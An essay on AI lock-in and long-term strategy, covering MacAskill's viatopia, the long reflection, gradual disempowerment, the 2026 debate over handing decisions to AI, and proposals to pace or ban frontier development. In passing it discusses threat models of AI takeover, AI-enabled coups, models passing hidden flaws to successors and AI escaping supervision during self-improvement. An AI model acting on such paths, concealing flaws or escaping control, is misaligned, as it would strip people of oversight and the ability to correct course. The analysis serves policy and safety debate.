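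In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that events within our lifetimes will affect the future for much of civilisation's lifespan. He relies on path dependence, the lasting influence of early events on outcomes that could have gone otherwise. He treats lock-in as a strong form of path dependence.

A constitution enforced by AI could be impossible to undo. A dominant country could train an AI to uphold the constitution and build military and police robots that obey it. Whenever a dispute arose, the country could reload the original AI, as if the US Supreme Court could consult James Madison and Alexander Hamilton. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could inspect the aims of the other's systems.

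Immortality would remove the limit that death has always placed on a ruler's time in power. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his own mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Most future beings will probably be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, so a dictator could also keep power without repression by creating citizens who sincerely approve of the dictatorship. Even a free society might give every new mind the moral opinions of the day, and so lose the progress that comes from young people disagreeing with their elders.

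Space settlement could make a distribution of power permanent even if nobody ruled the world. If a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever claims it first can keep it. MacAskill thinks the claiming could start surprisingly soon after AI begins to speed up technology, because sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total output. (Capturing that much energy would itself require an enormous industry in space.)

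A temporary hold on power could become permanent. Suppose the leaders of a world government can secure only ten years in office. If they use those years to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40, they have reached what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Their chance of keeping power indefinitely depends on how quickly the risk of failure falls from one stage to the next. If each stage has a 90 percent chance of success, they have only a 35 percent chance of completing ten stages. If the chance of failure starts at 10 percent and halves at every stage, they have about an 81 percent chance of never losing power.

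MacAskill estimates that this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in the value of the future, mostly through something other than extinction or AI taking control from humanity. This is his personal judgement, and he gives no calculation for it. For example, if the future will be either excellent or worthless, with even odds today, moving the odds to about 79 to 21 in either direction would remove a third of the variance. He therefore expects this century to matter a great deal but to leave most of the uncertainty in place.

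### Has anything ever lasted?

History has always been in flux, which is an obvious objection to the idea that advanced AI could make some outcomes permanent. Empires fall, religions split, and hardly anything a ruler decided 3,000 years ago still has a traceable effect. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. The comparison helps only if something is slowing change, so his list of mechanisms matters. Rulers die, rivals compete and inventions upset the existing order, and advanced AI could weaken all of these causes of change, so past flux is poor evidence about a world without them. His reply is less convincing about the next few decades, when AI will probably produce more inventions and more rivalry than ever.

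Others accept that some effects last but think extinction is the only one we can predict. MacAskill replies that human extinction might not end civilisation in this part of space. If most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would probably build a civilisation eventually. Even if none did, he puts the chance that aliens would one day settle this part of space at around 50 percent. In either case, preventing extinction would mostly affect which civilisation lives here.

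He adds that an AI that killed everyone would probably build a civilisation of its own. People who want to prevent that outcome have already judged that one lasting civilisation would be worse than another, so they can't dismiss every such judgement as hopeless. This is a good answer to someone who fears only AI takeover, though it doesn't make the other comparisons easy. Most people feel sure that a world run by an AI that had killed its makers would be bad, but they would be much less sure how a century of American dominance compares with a century of Chinese dominance.

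### Four questions about a planned step

Governments and developers can act before settling these debates. For each step they plan, they can ask what it rules out, who could reverse it, how hard that would be, and how long it would remain possible. The people who can reverse a step are often not the people who suffer if it goes wrong, and reversal usually gets harder over time.

| Step | What it rules out | Who could reverse it | At what cost | Until when |
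|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model's weights | Recalling the model or limiting its users | Nobody, once copies spread | Finding and destroying every copy | Publication |
| Using AI to build its successors | Little at first, later independent checks on new models | The company, or a government that orders it to stop | Slower research and perhaps a lost lead | People can no longer follow the work |
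| Handing public decisions to AI | Little at first, later doing the work without AI | Legislators and voters | Rebuilding lost skills | The trained staff have gone |
| Seizing power with AI | Elections, independent courts and opposition | Soldiers, officials and citizens, later only the rulers | A refused order at first, later a war | Loyal machines replace the people who could refuse |

A company can't recall a model once it has published the weights, because copies spread around the world, just as copies would make a permanent regime hard to remove. A company that keeps the weights can still publish them later, so when nobody yet knows how dangerous a model is, it is better to offer it first through the company's own computers.

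An irreversible release doesn't necessarily cause lock-in, though. Newer models soon overtake most old ones, and wide access may stop a few companies from becoming too powerful. If withholding a model's weights gave a company lasting control over everyone else, that could close off more options than publishing them would. So the four questions apply to withholding a model as well as to releasing it.

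### Letting AI build its successors

AI companies have already partly taken the second step. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's codebase in September. The share of research that Claude leads is a more useful figure. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told the US Senate that month that Claude leads 26 percent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February (*On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, 2026). If people still choose the experiments and understand the results, they can go back to writing the code themselves and will lose mainly time. If an AI system chose the experiments, they also have to work out what it did and why.

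Suppose a model passes a hidden flaw to its successor and researchers discover the flaw three generations later. They would need to return to the last model that people checked for themselves. They can do that only if the company kept the model, the records of its training and enough staff who understand both. Keeping them costs little compared with training a new model, so a company that automates its research has no good excuse for not keeping them.

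Amodei has said that developers may need to slow down or stop at this step. In November, he said that if AI systems built new generations of AI with too little supervision, their abilities could grow faster than people could control or adapt to (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek).

### The November 2026 dispute

Amodei made that remark during a public argument about whether people should ever hand decisions over to superintelligent AI. The argument began on 25 November, when *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) appeared in Axios. It cited people familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic, who said some employees agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. The article also quoted a February interview in which Amodei said that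 "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake, but noted that he had described many cases where people should stay in charge even if they decide less well. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

People who favour handing decisions to AI often mention driverless cars. They say that once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. They argue that if AI could also cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control would be irrational or even wrong.

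Executives at Anthropic's rivals spoke against a handover to AI without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wants people to have agency over the future, and at a conference in November he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei responded on the day the article appeared. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He opposes letting AI govern society, but thinks it is often desirable for AI to complete a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything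 different in their products". Axios stood by its article. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with Amodei.

Critics doubt that these statements settle the matter. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds Amodei's answer consistent with his earlier public statements. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, argues that no company has a stable plan for building superintelligence and staying in charge of it, and that the only real alternative to a handover is not to build it. He discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to use trustworthy AI systems to monitor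 other AI systems and stay ahead of them. Barak expects people to lose control quickly on the current path, and his proposal would need a cap on the speed of progress that he doesn't know how to set.

Amodei's distinction between tasks and government is useful, and we can use the four questions to see where it matters most. A transport ministry that allows driverless cars on the roads can ban them after a series of crashes. But if AI systems ran the ministry, compiled the crash statistics and advised the legislators, people would have no independent way to find out that a ban was needed. Decisions about whether to take back control are therefore the last that people should hand over, however well AI makes other decisions.

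Suppose that a benefits agency with 1,000 case officers gives their work to an AI system that makes fewer mistakes. If the agency keeps 100 officers working on cases, and each can train three new ones a year, it could return to full strength in less than two years. If it keeps ten, that would take more than three years, and if it keeps none, it would have to hire from elsewhere or start from nothing. The agency can therefore benefit from better decisions and still be able to go back, as long as someone pays for officers who seem unnecessary. An expiry clause, which ends the arrangement on a set date unless legislators renew it, would at least make them consider how hard it would be to go back before it becomes too difficult.

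### Seizing power with AI

In most coups, the plotters need thousands of people to follow orders, and each of them can refuse. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers, police and officials would remove this obstacle, both for a government's rulers and for a small group trying to overthrow them.

An AI-assisted seizure of power is the worst of the four steps because it takes away people's ability to reverse other mistakes. MacAskill grants that a dictator might later give up power or think hard about how to use it, so a seizure doesn't determine every detail of the future. But dictators rarely have to defend their opinions against critics. The people most likely to become global dictators are also more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. He argues that rulers of every kind have a reason to keep power, because it helps them protect whatever they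 value.

The best time to prevent a seizure of power is before armed forces depend on AI, while soldiers can still stop one by refusing orders. Governments could require military AI systems to refuse unlawful orders and give several independent bodies the right to inspect them. These protections use much the same methods as an AI-enforced constitution, so they could also make a bad law permanent. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests reducing that danger by designing institutions that resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. Viatopia, MacAskill's term for an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future, would presumably need such protections.

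### Losing influence without deciding to

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of society without anyone seizing it, so there would be no leaders to identify and oppose, as there are in a coup. It argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Around 60 percent of US national income goes to workers, and consumers, who mostly earn their money by working, account for about 70 percent of spending. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems did nearly all the work, companies and governments would have much less reason to care what people want.

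Competition would drive the change. A company that has people check every decision will lose business to one that doesn't. Students who expect AI to take over a profession will stop training for it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people will make AI more necessary. The companies that profit can then spend money to influence laws and public opinion. Total output might rise throughout, so the problem would not show up in the usual economic statistics. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to give its citizens a say.

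The benefits agency shows how this can happen without anyone deciding to give up control. Its managers may keep only ten officers because they know they can hire others from 19 similar agencies. If the managers of all 20 agencies reason the same way, each decision looks easy to reverse, but together they leave the country with 200 officers, down from 20,000. A government will miss this if it asks the four questions about one agency at a time, so it also has to ask what would happen if every agency took the same step.

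Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts leave out the people who would resist. In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, every feedback loop makes the problem worse, and society moves towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička instead expects movements for and against AI, large differences between countries and perhaps major conflict before the most advanced systems arrive. Some of the trends could stop or reverse. Castro reports one sign of resistance, a survey in which 57 percent of Americans opposed the construction of a data centre in their community.

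The pace of change so far also gives some reason for doubt. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, describes a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will inevitably take over from people as the main force in society. He rejects it in *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay presented as his own view and not necessarily OpenAI's. In the lecture on which he based the essay, he said that people who held the consensus view five or ten years ago would have expected today's AI to cause far more unemployment and loss of human control than it has (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He also accepted that he could be wrong if companies run entirely by AI begin to beat human competitors.

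Believing that an outcome is inevitable can weaken resistance to it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who expects AI to rule humanity permanently. He would prefer a different outcome, but he sees no other option once superintelligence exists, and he doesn't believe anyone can prevent superintelligence now.

A gradual loss of influence isn't inevitable, as Jedlička argues, but opposition works best while people still have something to withhold. Workers can strike effectively only if their employers need them, and voters can insist on a return to human officials only if some people still know how to do the job. A hospital or ministry can check whether its staff can still do the work by running without its AI systems for a week each year. If the work takes twice as long this year and four times as long the next, its managers know they are losing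 the chance to go back.

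## Choosing an intermediate goal when the final goal is unknown

A government that avoids irreversible mistakes still has to decide what it is trying to achieve. People have never agreed on what an ideal society is, so some philosophers recommend an intermediate goal: a society in a good position to work out what the best future is and then reach it.

### Why keep many futures open

In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) points out that most utopias proposed since Plato's *Republic* look dystopian today, although the writers who proposed them were confident in them. In an interview that Stocker quotes in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, MacAskill gives the example of Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious but still defended slavery. A utopia designed today would probably contain equally bad errors, and a government that made that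 utopia permanent would make its errors permanent too.

The best futures may also be hard to reach even for a rich and peaceful society. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill in *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, free to live as they like on a restored Earth, with no war and hardly any animal suffering. Most of us would be delighted with it, but Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a single mistake could still lose most of the value such a society might have had.

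One possible mistake is giving the wrong legal status to digital minds, meaning AI systems that are conscious or matter morally for some other reason. If they far outnumber people and the law treats them as property, most of the population may live much worse than it could. If they get full voting rights, they may soon outvote everyone else, which would be a disaster if human values have some special importance. People might also misunderstand wellbeing. They could fill the future with machines that feel bliss but have no friends and achieve nothing, or they could devote everything to rich and varied lives when only bliss matters. These mistakes could go unnoticed because everyone with power gets what they want.

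The argument relies heavily on multiplication. Suppose the value of a future depends on ten factors, each scored from 0 to 1. A society that gets nine of them perfect and scores 0.1 on the last has an average of 0.91, but the product is only 0.1. Even a society that scores 0.9 on all ten ends up with 0.35. Someone who thinks the factors add up can accept every example above and still believe that a wonderful future is easy to reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious. It implies that a 60 percent chance of a near-best future and a 40 percent chance of extinction would be a better prospect than the certainty of many futures that look wonderful. (They add that it could still be wrong to take such a gamble with other people's lives.)

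If few of the possible futures are good, keeping many open isn't enough, because a society that drifted at random would almost certainly miss the good ones. The argument also depends on later generations knowing more than we do and acting on it. Toby Ord is optimistic about this because of the moral progress of the last three thousand years. But we measure moral progress by our own values, and any society whose values had changed would look back and see an improvement. Factual knowledge is less open to this doubt, and many old moral errors rested on factual ones, such as false beliefs about what women could do.

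### Viatopia and the long reflection

MacAskill calls his intermediate goal viatopia, from words meaning "by way of this place". He compares it to educating a teenager who doesn't yet know what career to choose, and to lost travellers climbing to higher ground to see where they are.

In his exact definition, a "best feasible" outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. A viatopia is a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, using the probabilities that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would give. An outcome is the whole history of a society, so someone who thinks a coup spoils whatever follows it can count the coup against that future.

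Some odd cases fit this definition. If extinction is assigned zero value, a society with a 55 percent chance of the best feasible outcome and a 45 percent chance of extinction is a viatopia. So is a society that has permanently adopted exactly the right values and left itself no other options. Low risk and open options are therefore MacAskill's ideas about how to meet the definition, not part of it.

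Viatopia grew out of the "long reflection", an earlier proposal by Ord and MacAskill. Under that proposal, humanity would first reduce existential risk to almost nothing, then spend a long time working out what is valuable before doing anything as irreversible as settling other star systems. *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) collects suggested lengths that run from centuries to millions of years. MacAskill once imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, which is short compared with the billions of years that humanity or its successors might last. He now treats the long reflection as one possible viatopia. Another is the philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which many communities follow their own ideals, nobody can impose an ideal on anyone else, and people are free to leave.

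Supporters of a long reflection may ask AI developers for very different things. In a comment on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord says he meant the reflection to come before superintelligence, since nobody has to accept the risk of building it, and ideally to last thousands of years. MacAskill's essay on viatopia is about the period after superintelligence arrives, and he suggests that AI could do so much thinking that the reflection might be quite short.

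### Designing an ideal or solving one problem at a time

The main alternative to designing an ideal society is to fix the most urgent problems one by one. The philosopher Karl Popper called this piecemeal engineering, and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls it protopianism. MacAskill thinks this approach has a lot of merit, but he expects advanced AI to bring many huge problems at once, and the approach offers no way to decide which to fix first.

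A reader of his essay asked when the two approaches would recommend different actions, since someone who solves problems one at a time also wants less war and more wealth. They would differ on space law, for example. Unclear rules for claiming other star systems harm nobody today, so a government that deals with urgent problems would leave them alone. A government aiming for viatopia would try to agree on rules before anyone could send a probe, because the first claims might be impossible to reverse. Small reforms have the great advantage that people can correct them, but we can't assume this will remain true of reforms involving advanced AI.

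### What a viatopia would need

Rawls described "primary goods", such as health and freedom of thought, which rational people want whatever their other goals are. MacAskill offers a provisional list of similar goods for a whole society, including material abundance, scientific and technological ability, gains from trade, a very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid war and other wasteful competition.

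These goods are useful for most aims. A religious community and a space agency can both use more money, and neither gains from a nuclear war. But the list isn't completely neutral, because some conservative and religious people believe technological progress destroys traditional ways of life. The goods also help people with terrible aims. A regime that wants to persecute a minority can do it more thoroughly if it is rich, technologically advanced and at peace with its neighbours.

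MacAskill therefore adds conditions that would help a society steer well. The society should keep a wide variety of futures possible and help people reflect on their values. Public debate should let better arguments win over time, and decisions should give people as much as possible of what they value. These arrangements should also be hard to overturn.

Another reader noticed that neither list mentions the concentration of power, though MacAskill does care about it. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), he said that any single ruler probably has the wrong moral views, even after reflection. Widely shared power deserves its own place on the list, since a dictator could plausibly claim to provide most of the other items.

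### Cures now or institutions first

MacAskill asks whether society should speed up AI to cure disease or slow down to gain wisdom, security and the ability to coordinate. Suppose a government can approve an advanced AI project today, with one company in control, or wait two years while it sets up independent inspectors and divides control among several bodies. Suppose also that the best feasible future is worth 100 and a mediocre one 10. If approval today gives a 30 percent chance of the best future and a 70 percent chance of the mediocre one, the expected value is 37, which is too low for a viatopia. If waiting raises the chance of the best future to 55 percent, the expected value is 59.5, which is high enough. A government aiming for viatopia would therefore wait, because the cures would still come two years later, while a company given control today might never give it up.

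The delay would still be terrible for people who are ill. If AI prevented a quarter of the world's 62 million yearly deaths as soon as it arrived, waiting two years would mean about 31 million more deaths. Those deaths barely affect the calculation, because it covers the whole history of a society that might last for millions of years. Anyone who takes a person-affecting view will reject that result, although MacAskill intends viatopia to be useful to people with many different moral views.

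The government may have an option between the two extremes. A reader of *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggests that supporters of a pause could promise to keep using existing models for medicine and manufacturing while restricting the development of stronger ones. This would delay some cures, but probably far fewer than stopping everything would.

The goal doesn't specify what to do when two items on the list conflict. Suppose that constant monitoring of every biology laboratory and private computer would halve the risk of an engineered pandemic, but also give the agency doing it the means to crush any opposition. The monitoring would reduce catastrophic risk at the expense of keeping options open, and MacAskill doesn't say how much weight either should get. *Long reflection*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes such trade-offs as pervasive. If they are, humanity can't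 simply make itself safe first and reflect afterwards.

### Terrible options stay open too

People who put preventing suffering first have a special reason to distrust keeping options open, because they worry about "s-risks", futures with astronomical amounts of suffering, such as one in which trillions of conscious digital workers live in misery. Lukas Gloor's *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* describes moral views of this kind, which mainly aim to reduce suffering or other bad things.

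According to a well-known argument, even these people should help humanity survive. Extinction is permanent, while a surviving humanity could study the matter further and, if the future looked bad enough, decide not to settle space or even decide to end itself. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* replies that people in the worst futures wouldn't have this choice, because those futures would not have become so bad if the people in charge were kind, thoughtful and able to coordinate. The essay quotes Gloor, who expects most future suffering to come from events that accidentally pass a point of no return, and much less from decisions made after years of careful thought.

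The option might be worth little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 90 percent chance of careful rulers, who would cause 10 units of suffering by settling space, and a 10 percent chance of cruel ones, who would cause 1,000. The expected suffering is 9 + 100 = 109 units. If the careful rulers conclude that suffering matters most and stay at home, but the cruel rulers settle space anyway, expected suffering falls by 9 units, or about 8 percent.

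Gloor grants that the option still has some value, partly because our descendants may make discoveries that change how we think about these risks. The essay recommends working to make the future better if humanity survives, not extinction, and MacAskill wants this work too. The objection therefore weakens a policy of pursuing survival regardless of the consequences much more than it weakens viatopia, which includes steering away from dystopias. But it does mean that some options are worth closing early. For example, before an industry depends on digital minds that suffer, a government could ban their creation.

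How many options we should close depends on how much weight we give to suffering. MacAskill estimates that suffering should have about four to ten times the weight of happiness. The exact weight can determine whether a future is better than extinction. Suppose a future has a 90 percent chance of containing one unit of happiness and a 10 percent chance of containing one unit of suffering. With a weight of four, its expected value is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. With a weight of ten, it is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so extinction would be better. MacAskill suspects that making good futures better is generally a higher priority than preventing terrible ones, because he expects missed opportunities to be more common and because s-risks are hard to reduce, though he is far from certain.

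### People who are no wiser than we are

Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, doubts that more time to think would be enough. He thinks that people are bad at philosophy and don't realise it, that they treat morality as a competition for status, and that plausible arguments easily mislead them. Commenting on MacAskill's essay, he adds that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so it is unclear who could tell whether the better ones were winning.

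Future people may also have worse values than we hope. They might support harsh retribution, or accept enormous suffering for some great good. A reader of the option value essay compares them to machines that care only about making paperclips and pause to reflect at length on whether to make them green or blue. That pause would not be reassuring, because the machines would make paperclips either way.

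A long pause could even make people think less clearly. The essay *the long reflection as the great stagnation* argues that societies and firms that misunderstood the world have suffered for it in war and commerce. If growth stopped, people could gain only at one another's expense, and they would use moral arguments mainly to claim a larger share. MacAskill has suggested that migration might show which societies are better to live in, but the essay points out that a pleasant society may be living off its neighbours.

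Ord agrees with much of Dai's list and sees correcting these flaws as part of the long reflection. He wants to continue the messy process of philosophy, politics, religion and civil society that led to past progress, and he is wary of a formal structure that could trap it. Because that progress happened alongside war, trade and growth, it supports his proposal, in which most ordinary change continues, better than it would support a static world. Dai thinks humanity can't be safe until it has corrected most of its flaws, because overconfident people might end the reflection early or lead it somewhere bad. Ord would still deal with the immediate dangers first.

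Present people have the same flaws as future people, so doubts about future people are a reason to make permanent decisions now only if waiting is likely to make people worse or to give the decision to someone worse. For example, someone who fears a dictatorship within 20 years may sensibly want to make some protections permanent this year.

### A world authority

The economist Robin Hanson thinks a long reflection would need something that could fairly be called a world government. Similar small choices by many people add up within a few decades to changes that are far too hard to reverse. Preventing such change for centuries would take much more intrusive control than preventing a nuclear war. People would get used to a static world and come to think of it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could make it last forever.

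Stocker sees a similar problem with starting the reflection. Removing the danger of nuclear war might require a global government or a single dominant power, but whether to create one is the kind of question people were supposed to reflect on first. The reflection would also be hard to sustain. If the first group to explore the galaxy would gain an enormous advantage, each group has a reason to leave before the others.

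Ord calls Hanson's version a straw man. He says neither he nor MacAskill proposed stopping all new technology, and that they would delay only radical steps such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy. This is a good answer to the charge that they want a static world. But if ordinary change continues, it will close off many futures, as Hanson says. Someone would also have to prevent every group on Earth from building superintelligence for centuries, even as computers became cheaper.

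A short reflection would be much easier to enforce. If AI did most of the thinking, the reflection might take years instead of millennia, but people would first have to build an AI capable of this. Stocker points out that humanity could set itself on a path to dystopia while building that AI. Ord's version avoids this danger, but only if the ban holds for a very long time.

MacAskill would reduce the danger of a single authority by sharing control of a superintelligence project among several democracies, though he admits a "huge tension" between such a project and his fear of concentrated power. He thinks any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian during this period, but that five are unlikely to all do so. If each had an independent 20 percent chance, the chance for all five would be about 0.03 percent. The real figure would be higher because one economic crisis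 or AI-driven propaganda campaign could affect them all.

### Rights, stability and vagueness

Flexibility can threaten rights and democracy. A minority whose freedom of worship depends on a yearly vote is much less secure than one with constitutional protection, and a democracy that keeps the option of abolishing elections may lose all its other options. Stein notes in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill* that openness and flexibility are controversial values, which later generations may regret. MacAskill's list partly answers this worry because it includes stability, but a viatopia would then have to close some options to protect others, so we can't judge it by counting the options it leaves.

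Another objection is that viatopia is too vague a goal to guide anyone. One reader asked why people who are bad at describing utopia would be any better at describing viatopia. MacAskill's comparison with a teenager's education suggests an answer, but we know that education is useful because we have seen millions of teenagers grow up. We have never seen a society reach a near-best future, so we don't know which intermediate states lead to one.

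People with very different politics could also adopt the same goal. One reader proposed competitive markets as the best route to viatopia, with taxes on the harm firms cause and rules to prevent monopoly. Ord replied that a market can be efficient, in the economist's sense, while one person does extremely well and eight billion are miserable. The reader agreed that redistribution matters, but the definition of viatopia alone wouldn't have settled their argument.

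The goal becomes much clearer when someone states which option to keep, for whom and until when. A legislature can act more easily on a requirement that the courts still be able to hear every case without AI in 2035 than on an instruction to keep its options open, because it can count the judges and test whether they could do the work.

### Fixing a process or fixing an outcome

MacAskill compares viatopia to the US Constitutional Convention of 1787, which established a way of making decisions and left room for later generations to experiment. Fixing a process seems much safer than fixing an outcome, because people who lose one decision can try to win the next.

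The Convention did some of both. The constitution it wrote prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and nobody could amend that clause in the meantime. It also guarantees each state an equal number of senators unless the state itself agrees to have fewer, which has given small states extra influence over laws ever since. Rules about who takes part and how votes count always affect the results. The voting rights of digital minds are an extreme case, because no voting rule is neutral enough to leave the outcome open. If each copy of a digital mind gets a vote, the copies may soon run the country, and if none of them do, people will decide how to treat them.

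A process also needs a rule about whether people may use it to abolish the process. Allowing this would let a temporary majority vote for a permanent dictatorship, but forbidding it would mean that the founders had made at least one outcome permanent.

The distinction between fixing a process and fixing an outcome is therefore a matter of degree, but it is still useful. A practical test is whether people who lose under a rule can later use the same process to change it. Regular elections pass this test. A law that lets only the rulers' descendants vote fails, even though it describes a process. A ban on torture fixes an outcome, but it is still worth having because, without it, people could be tortured before the next election gave them a chance to change the law.

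The test suggests protecting digital minds from cruelty first and deciding later whether to give them votes. If they turned out to feel nothing, legislators could repeal the protection, but they might be unable to take votes away from digital minds once those minds were the majority. The drawback is that, if digital minds are conscious, they would have no say in how people treat them during the delay.

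## Setting the pace of development

Choosing an intermediate goal leaves open how fast AI should advance. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work and institutions can keep up. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Competition makes it very hard for any company or country to slow down alone, so the signatories wanted to make a slowdown possible, though they didn't call for an immediate one.

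### Risk from time and risk from advances

Whether slowing down makes people safer depends on where the danger comes from. Some risk builds up over time, because a dangerous model could escape control in any month that it is running. Other risk comes with each advance, because a newly trained, stronger model has properties that nobody yet knows. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calls these state hazard and step hazard, a distinction that goes back to Bostrom's 2014 book.

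Suppose that running the current models carries a hazard of 0.5 percent a month, and that each new generation adds a one-time hazard of 3 percent. Four generations in one year bring a hazard of 6 percent from time and 12 percent from the advances, which makes the chance of catastrophe about 16 percent. If companies spread the same four generations over two years, the hazard from time doubles and the hazard from the advances stays the same, so the chance rises to 21 percent.

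In this example, slowing down therefore does more harm than good unless people make use of the extra year. If they use it for safety work that halves both kinds of hazard, the chance of catastrophe falls to about 11 percent. A complete pause removes the risk from new advances while it lasts, but the models that people already use remain dangerous.

### The case for prohibition

Yudkowsky and Soares think no speed is safe with present methods. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a model performs well, rather than writing its goals into it, and nobody can tell from those numbers what it would pursue once it was powerful enough to ignore its makers. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first serious failure with superintelligence to kill everyone. The methods would therefore have to work on the first real attempt, and they think today's are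 nowhere near good enough.

They propose a treaty with no end date. As Bostrom describes it, the treaty would ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. Inspectors would have to find large collections of AI chips anywhere in the world, and the book suggests a limit as low as eight of the best 2024 chips outside monitored sites. Algorithm research would be much harder to detect because some of it needs little more than a few clever people and an ordinary computer.

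Häggström also wants to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 50 doesn't help much if the driver has no idea where the edge is.

A less absolute prohibition would ban advanced AI only until a developer shows that it is safe. Bostrom thinks that in theory this might be better than an outright ban, but that regulators would struggle to write sensible criteria. A supporter of prohibition can reply that developers shouldn't build a system if no one can say what would count as adequate evidence that it is safe.

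The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Officials would have to test models for the listed traits, so the ban's reach would depend on how the list is worded. Reason objects that the ban would cover AI that already exists. In November, Casar said a priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. To enforce that ban, officials would need to see how companies use AI in their own research.

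Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He cites the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first, and he believes that people can build it safely. Anthropic would stop, he says, if it came to believe otherwise. Much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is about whether lessons from weaker models will still hold for much stronger ones. If they do, developers can progress in steps and correct mistakes as they go. Otherwise, years of good results with weaker models would be little evidence that the first system capable of killing everyone is safe.

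### Limits on computing power and on models used for research

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, wants governments to slow development without necessarily stopping it. Its *How to pace the US frontier* proposes four options, which the group would mostly introduce in order of difficulty.

The easiest way to slow development is a temporary pause on improving the strongest models, including those that companies use only internally. A government could require companies to spend all their computing power on running existing models for customers. Auditors would have to check that no chips are training or improving models. Companies would keep earning money and people would keep using the models, but safety research that needs many chips would stop too. The group therefore sees this as a stopgap.

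A longer-lasting rule would require a company to use minimum shares of its computing power for customers and for safety research. For example, minimums of 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research would leave 5 percent for making models more capable. Auditors would need to see how the company uses its chips. The company would also have to agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside, because otherwise it could pay a customer to do some of its research.

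The hardest part is telling safety research from capability research, since many projects are both. The group would require companies to publish the results and most of the code from the safety share. A company that used this share to improve its models would pay the full cost and give the benefit to its competitors. But if companies have to publish too much, they may keep their most advanced methods out of safety experiments, making the experiments less relevant to the most advanced models. The group suggests starting at about 5 percent and raising the share once the rule works.

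*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a later version of the idea, in which companies regularly report how they use their computing power and independent auditors verify the reports. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use it to set up something more durable.

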